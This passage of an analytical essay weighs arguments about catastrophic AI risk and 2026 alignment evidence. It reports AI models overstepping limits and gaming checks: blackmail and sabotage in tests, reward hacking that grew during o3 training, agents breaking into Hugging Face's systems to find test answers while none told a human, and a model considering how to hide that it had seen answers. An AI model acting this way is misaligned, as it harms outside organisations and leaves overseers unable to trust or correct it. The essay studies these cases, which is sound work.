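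Advocates can accept all of that and still think there will be one critical try. Suppose developers build ten generations of a system, each a little more capable, and only the tenth could take control if it tried. The faults they find and fix in the first nine are those a system shows when it cannot win. A system that would seize control only if it expected to succeed would give no sign of this in those nine generations, just as the translation agent described earlier leaves its off switch alone while the staff are likely to catch it. Good behaviour in weak systems is then evidence about strong ones only if the same motives produce it in both. Some advocates add that developers still meet unexpected misbehaviour in today's systems, which are easier to align, and that the same rate of surprises in a system able to overpower people would be fatal.

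The essay compares this suspicion to wondering whether a colleague who brings biscuits to the office means to poison everyone, which is implausible without specific evidence. But developers train a chatbot until it seems friendly, while nobody selected the colleague from millions of candidates for seeming generous. The chatbot's friendliness is therefore weaker evidence than the colleague's, though it is still some evidence.

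Gradual growth helps more than the ten-generation example suggests. To avoid detection, a system has to judge correctly when it could win, and if growth is slow, some systems would probably misjudge this and get caught. Developers can also use earlier models they trust to monitor later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by comparing AI systems to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once they mature, however fast they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist. A better answer would be that slow growth gives the keepers time to find out what the dragons want and change it.

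The argument that developers get only one critical try is therefore strongest if AI that improves AI could take a system from harmless to overpowering within weeks. If progress is slower, the argument also depends on dangerous systems concealing their aims for years and across many versions. The engineering argument depends on each new model being only slightly harder to contain than the last. It also depends on developers noticing faults and stopping to repair them, and competition may leave them little time to do either.

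### Three other optimists

Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, puts more weight on safeguards around a model than on the model's goals. He imagines engineers who remove a car's seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes, crash it, and announce that cars are inherently unsafe. He thinks most of the alarming AI incidents come from tests of that sort. He also argues that, outside medicine, the dangers of a new technology nearly always appear soon after people start using it. There are important exceptions, such as chlorofluorocarbons, which industry adopted around 1930 but chemists did not link to ozone damage until 1974. A danger that depends on a system becoming powerful would also appear late.

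Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy, places AI among general-purpose technologies such as writing and expects it to be more important than most of them. In his 2026 essay *2023*, named after the year he formed these views, he rejects the idea that one model could transform the world so quickly that people would have no influence over the result, and complains that its advocates let superintelligence do whatever their argument requires. A response on LessWrong, *What if superintelligence is just weak*, objects that an AI system need not be omnipotent to defeat humanity, only better than people at what matters. Ball does not claim that alignment is easy. In *The Beauty of Something Grown* (October 2026), he writes that developers steer models by "poking and prodding" them, without knowing why it works when it does. He compares this with the steam engine, which people used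 long before they had a theory of heat, and hopes that interpretability research will supply the missing theory.

Alex Turner, whose proofs about power-seeking were covered in the discussion of instrumental convergence, once put the chance of doom at 80 to 85 per cent if people built human-level AI. In 2026, just after resigning from Google DeepMind over a military contract, he told the podcast Doom Debates that he began to change his mind in early 2022, after meeting Quintin Pope, a fellow researcher at Oregon State University. Pope later put his own estimate at about 5 per cent in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Turner now says that technical alignment has gone "super awesome". But he thinks companies are developing AI too quickly, and would not call what they are doing safe development.

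These four positions would fail for different reasons. If training gives developers little control over a model's goals, the Mechanize essay and Turner are both wrong, but Ball could still say that a badly aligned system would lack the power to defeat everyone. If a superintelligence could defeat everyone, Ball would lose his main argument, while Turner's would be unaffected. Hanania's seatbelt comparison requires only that safety measures work, which becomes harder as AI systems get better at finding weaknesses in them. Turner's view doesn't support the idea that alignment research is unnecessary, since he credits that research with the progress.

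### What the experiments of 2026 found

Kutasov and colleagues tried to eliminate the misbehaviour seen in Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment", in which a model with a goal and access to a fictional company's emails can pursue the goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declines temptations very similar to those in the tests, but the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When they used transcripts in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With roughly three times as much of this data, 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1 per cent.

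A smaller dataset, of just three million tokens and less similar to the test, brought the same improvement. In its conversations the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma, and the AI gives careful advice. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which dealt with blackmail, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's public summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 had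 used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

This is close to what we would expect if the engineering argument were right. Developers saw a fault, found its probable cause in safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, and fixed it with methods that also worked in new situations. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had reached a near-zero blackmail rate through training on cases that resembled the test, misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the two equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating, and they call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

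*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines cheating of that kind. The researchers wanted to tell whether a model follows the rule of doing what people want or the rule of doing what the grader rewards, as in the coding example. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning. Both kinds of model behave identically while the grader rewards what people want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

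The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the grader's verdict influences the model, the copies should act differently, and the size of the difference measures how strong that influence is. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party.

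| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model also tended to become more sensitive to the grader across 14 coding tests in which the only issue was style, such as which quotation marks to use. Its responses to conflicts between users, leadership and an invented EU law changed little, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, followed the grader much more closely after training that taught it to cheat, with the average shift in its behaviour rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

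These were unfinished versions of o3 that had received no safety training, and OpenAI never released them, so the figures are little evidence of how often a finished product lies. They do weaken the claim that developers get what they train for, at least if that means what they intended. The developers were trying to train a model that writes good code, but later versions had increasingly learned to aim for a good mark. Højmark and colleagues say more training may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks, which leaves the training with nothing to correct.

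In other work at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten faults already had public tests. Engineers who can reliably measure a fault now have a good chance of reducing it, but finding faults that nobody has measured is harder.

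The outlook for that task is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that some kinds of training carry over well and others badly, but it suggests that the successes are not yet typical. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As a result, developers who rely on reading that reasoning will catch less.

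### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

Both sides cite the break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model taking a test of hacking skill with reduced safeguards. Its agents entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for the test's answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so days of intrusion gained them nothing.

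Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. Some accounts say Hugging Face told OpenAI that its agents were involved, but OpenAI writes that it found the connection itself on 20 July, after its own security alert the day before. OpenAI also asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their 91-page analysis covers only the week from 7 to 13 July, so the account below of the model's training relies on OpenAI's own inquiry.

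Considerable evidence supports the reading that this was faulty engineering. OpenAI ran the test without the protections that surround its public products. When it later measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during the same test, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold once the model had the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software around it. OpenAI's monitors of models' written reasoning did not cover the test either. OpenAI says that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though by then it had improved its monitors using what the investigation had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, and one team had seen agents leaving each other messages in late May. Hanania's analogy of missing seatbelts fits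 these failures well.

A car in a crash test, however, has no inclination to hit the wall. With the safeguards off, the July test showed that many of the agents were disposed to break into another company's computers. In *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Scott Alexander concedes that the test environment was botched and guardrails were missing, but still calls this a textbook case of misalignment. He recalls that *AI 2027* predicted that, although early chatbots imitated people, training on long tasks would teach later systems to pursue success in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's findings support him. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the model, and training then reinforced it. Some agents refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the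 Effective Altruism Forum, notes that none of the more than 1,000 agents involved told a human.

Anthropic has published an assessment of four similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company had told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and that it later retreated from the letter.

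Both readings of what happened in July could be true, because a badly built test can still reveal that a model is badly aligned. But they lead to different expectations about later models.

| Later observation | Expected if the main cause was faulty engineering | Expected if the main cause was misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with full safeguards | Break-ins stay rare as models improve | Break-ins fall at first, then return as models learn to get past the safeguards |
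| Behaviour in tests without safeguards | Better once tasks offer a safe way to give up | Better only on tasks like those in training |
| Further reinforcement learning | Cheating declines as developers repair their graders | Models attend more to the grader even where it is accurate |
| Response to being watched | Little difference | Good behaviour under observation, concealment elsewhere |

The hundredfold drop fits the engineering column, but it comes from models that had not adapted to the safeguards. The number of runs also matters. If an unprotected agent attacked something in one run out of ten, a hundredfold drop would still leave 1,000 attacks in a million runs. The o3 results fit the column on goals. So does a case Alexander describes, in which Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test. A tool for reading the model's internal activity showed it considering how to hide this.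 OpenAI is acting on both readings. It has isolated its test environments more strictly and now requires monitoring of written reasoning for its stronger models. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Its decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short in alignment tests, suggests that two months of such work had not been enough.

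None of these incidents involved a system escaping for good. Alexander classes the July agents as misbehaving, using the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has left its developer's servers and acts to avoid control. The agents were in the middle range that Barnett and colleagues describe, capable enough to get past some controls but not to keep the access they had gained. Their developer had the chance to observe and correct them, as the essay predicts. It did so about eight weeks after the first signs, and it could reconstruct the agents' reasons largely because they had written them down.

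## The argument that talk of catastrophe misdirects attention and policy

A critic can accept that AI is powerful and hard to align and still think that public talk of catastrophe does more harm than good. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Most objections of this kind have appeared in newspapers, interviews and blogs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates three of these objections as premises and conclusions so that readers can judge each step. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development.

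### The Distraction Argument

Some critics argue that fear of a future disaster draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and reproducing bias.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
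2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's arrival explains both the investment and the worry about catastrophe. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Even if all four effects occurred, concern about one danger might increase concern about others, which would make premise 2 false. The paper accepts some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination may think it urgent to remove biased text from training data, while someone worried about superintelligence may think it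 useless.

A few American examples from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence, but a critic doesn't need to show the four effects. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue from scarcity instead. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. If preventing extinction becomes a global priority, other problems must get less attention. Rules written for one danger can also make another worse. For example, limits on the open release of models might stop an uncontrollable system from spreading, but they could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

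This version of the argument works even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere. But although attention is scarce, the extra attention to extinction could come from subjects unrelated to AI, in which case concern about today's AI harms would be unaffected or might even grow.

### What the survey experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about current problems. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,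 how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how much the same readers' ratings of immediate harms changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
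| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise in Study 1 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The fall in Study 2, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. The figures reported for Study 3 imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one as large as in Study 2. In every group of Study 3, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

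This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline distracts readers from other worries. It cannot test the argument from scarcity, because participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, while the public has now had months of coverage since Jacob Coxon's resignation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts the result for individuals but describes the effect on funding, regulation and the choice of experts as an open question.

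### Research agendas and news coverage

Counts of published papers suggest that catastrophe has not taken over the research agenda. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI safety research treats harm to Black communities, counts 4,226 papers on AI ethics and 2,182 on AI safety from 2020 to 2025. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, are about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. An earlier review by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), covered 383 papers published up to November 2023. Kasirzadeh writes in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that very few of these dealt explicitly with extinction and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical safeguards.

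These counts make it hard to claim that concern about extinction has crowded out everything else in academic research, but they probably understate its influence. More than half of the safety papers in the 2026 count are about interpretability or alignment training, which some researchers pursue because they fear catastrophe. Both reviews concentrate on peer-reviewed work, while AI companies publish much of their research as technical reports. Neither review can show what researchers would have studied if nobody had warned of extinction.

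*Whose Safety?* also reports that almost 94 per cent of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, while only about 1 per cent study people and 0.4 per cent audit a system. Research that documents harm to Black communities depends much more on studies of people and audits. A field can therefore overlook present harms because of its methods, even if it rarely mentions extinction.

Defining "safety" narrowly can have a similar effect. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if the word came to mean only preventing catastrophes caused by future systems. Funders would then automatically rank work on present harms lower, and officials would stop consulting the people who know most about those harms. Experts as a whole have not narrowed their concerns in this way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose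 the three areas of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation. The five-year limit, however, favours near-term dangers.

News coverage gives the critics better evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, observe in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) that the summer's break-ins by AI agents received far less coverage than Coxon's prediction of extinction. A speculative danger got more attention than a documented one. But the public had lost interest in the break-ins before Coxon resigned, so his warning did not draw attention away from them. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Gallup polls in which about half a per cent of Americans name AI or technology as the country's most important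 problem. Since AI gets so little public attention, a warning that brings in new readers could help the neglected subjects too.

### The Argument from Human Frailty

Some critics also argue that AI becomes dangerous through familiar human failings, including ignorance, carelessness, greed and malice, and that if people deal with those, they needn't spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

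1. AI poses an existential risk only where some human frailty contributes to it.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties reduces the existential risk.
3. Therefore, reducing those frailties reduces the existential risk.
4. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover.
6. Therefore, there is little need to spend much on them.

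Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks would shrink if people behaved better, but they reject premise 5 because finding out which failings matter most requires studying how a takeover could happen. They also argue that premise 1 faces a dilemma. If "frailty" has its ordinary meaning, the premise may be false, since research groups could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. If it covers every decision that turns out badly, the premise is true of all technology and gives no guidance.

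The Hugging Face break-in fits their reply. OpenAI's lapses were ordinary human mistakes, but part of its remedy, training models to stop when a task is impossible, was alignment research. Even a company that wanted only to correct its own carelessness would have needed to know why the agents kept going.

### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so even a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to chip-making. That would take a long time, and people could halt the process at any stage.

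1. An AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building a superintelligence at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to switch it off.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore, people are able to prevent an existential catastrophe by making the right decisions.

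Swoboda and colleagues consider the checkpoints unreliable once someone has built a superintelligence, since such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself to other computers. They find the checkpoint before then more promising, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. They are doubtful, because no leading AI company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

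The paper's reply on the later checkpoints assumes a good deal about what a superintelligence could do. Money and persuasion can speed up the construction of power stations and chip factories, but they can't make it instantaneous or invisible. The critics therefore have a better case on the physical checkpoints than the paper allows. The evidence on the earlier checkpoint has changed a little. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), other AI chief executives joined Dario Amodei in calling for a slowdown in September. But even OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is far from an agreement that binds its competitors.

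The argument also concludes only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe. Whether they will depends on someone noticing that the world has reached a checkpoint, which requires testing and research on deception. Richards and colleagues do not want that research to stop, and they expect some of it to bring immediate benefits. They object only to treating extinction by AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

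### Institutions and resilience first

These three arguments were easier to make when AI seemed far from human ability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid progress but still offer a version of them in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The essay announces a non-profit research organisation, STABL, and places STABL's outlook on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take bottlenecks, the human and organisational obstacles that slow AI's effects.

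Kapoor and colleagues think that too few people take seriously both AI and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives focus only on the technology and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's harshest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people focus only on the bottlenecks, treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want AI to fit around them. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

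Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy on risk on a forecast that highly capable models will remain widely available. If so, aligning one company's model does not protect anyone from other models that are unaligned or deliberately misused. They favour a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their essay on the safety movement gives pandemics as an example of where defences are lacking. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, yet governments have carried out only a minority of the recommendations that expert panels have made since 2009.

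These critics do not dismiss the risk. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure how close AI is to improving itself, because they want early warning if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments invest far too little in protecting against catastrophes, and that Amodei's suggestion that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet at least deserves study. They disagree with many advocates about superintelligence. In their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, they called the usual concept incoherent and argued that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

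Bottlenecks protect people from some dangers better than others, because slow institutions delay authorised uses of AI, including beneficial ones, much more than they delay an intruder. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but the agents that entered Hugging Face's computers did not need anyone to adopt them. Resilience would help against many misaligned systems of moderate ability, whatever their goals, but less against a system that could defeat every defence at once. The policy is therefore sufficient only if no such system arrives before the defences are ready.

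Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that it won't arrive soon. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test with better models.

### Whether anyone can estimate p(doom)

Evan Hubinger's estimate in September helped make p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, a familiar term. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes giving such an estimate as making up a number to avoid thinking through a complicated subject. Narayanan and Kapoor made a more detailed case against these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works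 for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate the risk of extinction from AI is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they know how often smaller asteroids strike and how impact energy relates to frequency. No such theory exists for progress in AI or for how governments will react to it. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ enormously, as they did in a months-long tournament in 2022 on the risk of extinction from AI by 2100.

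| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Expert forecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A good record on other questions can't show whom to trust about catastrophe either. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one always reported it and the other never gave a figure below 1 per cent, the second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, because very rare events make up so little of the record, identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

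They also warn that agreement may not mean much, since later forecasters can anchor on published figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found something similar when he put a standard survey question to 241 language models. The middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas those of 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating human writing, including published polls, so a user who asks several chatbots may see a consensus that does not exist among experts.

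Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In the preface, they say current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They support forecasts of events that people can check, such as AI's effects on jobs, and they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) objects to using extinction as the standard for judging AI risk. RAND's study of how AI might kill everyone dismissed nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads, although a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. The essay argues that a policy aimed at preventing extinction would overlook a catastrophe of that size. Its two writers, who say they have no expertise in AI, want more attention to misuse by governments and criminals.

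They also call misalignment an incoherent idea, because people apply it both to a model that follows an order to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks the rules to finish a task. The two uses are consistent if alignment includes staying within the developer's limits, since both models exceed them. They are right that developers, users and the public may want different things, and no definition settles whose limits should prevail. They also argue that every prominent incident came from tests, which they compare to trial flights of an aircraft. This comparison has the same weakness as Hanania's seatbelt analogy, because the agents in July broke into a real company's computers.

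### An unknown probability is not a low one

Suppose an official thinks the probability of catastrophe could be 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or 0.001 per cent, and has no reason to prefer any of the three. The average is about 3.4 per cent, nearly all of it from the highest figure. To bring the average below 0.1 per cent, the official would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that the 10 per cent estimate is wrong. If the evidence is as poor as Narayanan and Kapoor say, nobody could justify that much confidence.

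The example shows that not knowing the risk doesn't justify acting as if it were negligible. It doesn't make 3.4 per cent a good estimate, because the choice of candidates was arbitrary. If the highest candidate were 1 per cent instead of 10, the average would drop to about 0.4 per cent.

What to do then depends on the drawbacks of each measure. A safety test that reduced the risk by a tenth would save an expected 80 million of the world's eight billion people if the risk is 10 per cent, and 8,000 if it is 0.001 per cent, so a cheap test is worthwhile either way. A pause in development might reduce the risk by the same tenth but cause a million deaths by delaying new medicines. It would save more lives than it lost only if the risk is above 0.125 per cent, or one in 800. The official has no way of knowing whether it is.

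Narayanan and Kapoor would accept the test but reject the pause, because they want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their 2024 essay asks why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. The same reader points out that Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restrictions on AI would probably *increase* existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can estimate that risk. Their answer to the first point is that, to be legitimate, a government that limits people's freedom must give them a reason they can examine, so those who want restrictions have to justify their risk estimates.

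In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk. He argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he treats that as a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept for the whole species. Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any probability, however small. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those estimates worthless, so his reply will persuade only people who already give the estimates some weight.

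Price borrows a more useful comparison from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is so dangerous, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go because punishing the innocent is worse. A requirement to test models before release resembles the emergency room, since a false alarm wastes some time and money. A ban on releasing open models is closer to a criminal verdict, and it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before imposing one.

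Another comment on the 2024 essay points out a further problem with using p(doom) to judge alignment research. An estimate of the danger from an asteroid can leave out any attempt to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because developers try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent may be assuming that alignment research continues and mostly succeeds, and might say 20 per cent if it stopped. A low p(doom) is therefore not an argument against the research unless the person who gives it also says how much alignment research they assumed.

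## The charge that critics serve their own interests, and the same charge against advocates

Many people who reject the critics' arguments also distrust the critics. Advocates accuse executives with shares in AI companies, and academics with a field or a reputation to protect, of serving their own interests. They also accuse a few critics of not caring whether humanity survives, which is a charge about values rather than self-interest. Critics make much the same accusations in return, and by the American midterm elections of November 2026 each side could point to tens of millions of dollars that the other had spent.

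### Salaries and shares

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that people whose income, share options and standing depend on unobstructed AI development will struggle to accept that their product may be unsafe. They fear that any concession could lead to costly safety requirements, a moratorium or a ban. The charge can hold even if the critics are sincere. An engineer who would have to leave a well-paid job if she took the danger seriously may stop examining the question once she has found a reassuring argument, and then repeat that argument in good faith.

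One employee's choice hardly changes the risk of extinction, so this charge can still apply to AI employees even though they couldn't avoid the harm themselves, as a tobacco executive could by not smoking. Suppose the engineer's resignation would lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million and cost her $2 million. If she cared only about her own survival, she would have to value her life at $20 trillion to resign. So she has a reason to stay, and to believe whatever lets her stay with a clear conscience. A chief executive who can delay a whole model has more influence over the risk, and so a better selfish reason to judge it correctly.

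The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the company's stock market flotation in November 2026 raised $81 billion and that nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires. Yet some of the best-known warnings about AI come from inside the company, so making money from AI does not reliably lead people to believe it is safe. It may instead encourage them to believe that AI is dangerous and that their own employer is the right company to build it.

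### Careers and reputations

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, looked for signs that people were using scepticism about superintelligence for political ends. Perhaps the most significant signs came from academics protecting their field. Early AI researchers had made grand predictions that failed, and Britain's Science Research Council slashed its support for AI after the critical Lighthill report of 1973. A researcher who remembers such cuts has a reason to play down superintelligence, since another disappointment could lead to more of them. Baum thought this motive was weaker during a boom, when AI researchers have no need to defend the value of their work.

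Baum also suggested that Steven Pinker's view of AI serves a larger story about human progress and that Pinker may have reached his conclusion before doing the analysis, though Baum knew of no evidence about Pinker's actual motives. Scott Alexander criticizes Pinker's record of underrating new models. Pinker declined to debate Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, and Shapira later discussed with the writer Robert Wright whether Pinker owed his opponents a debate. The refusal is weak evidence of evasion, because Pinker has since answered Alexander twice in writing, where readers can check his arguments more carefully than at a live event.

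Yann LeCun has a commercial interest as well as a reputation at stake. His Paris company, AMI Labs, builds models of the physical world (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*), so his claim that language models are a dead end is also an argument for his own product. He was making that claim years before he had the company, so the company cannot have caused the belief, though it could make the belief harder to give up.

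### People who would accept a successor

The charge about values applies to people who think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. The best-known is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. He gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023, and in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he explained why he thinks succession is inevitable.

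1. Humanity has no government or organisation that can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton adds that people can choose whether to be horrified by such successors or to think of them as offspring and take pride in what they achieve. He includes augmented humans among the possible successors, so succession in his sense need not mean that everyone dies. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began in 2022 and wants faster technological progress, likewise professes no special loyalty to biological life in its founding notes.

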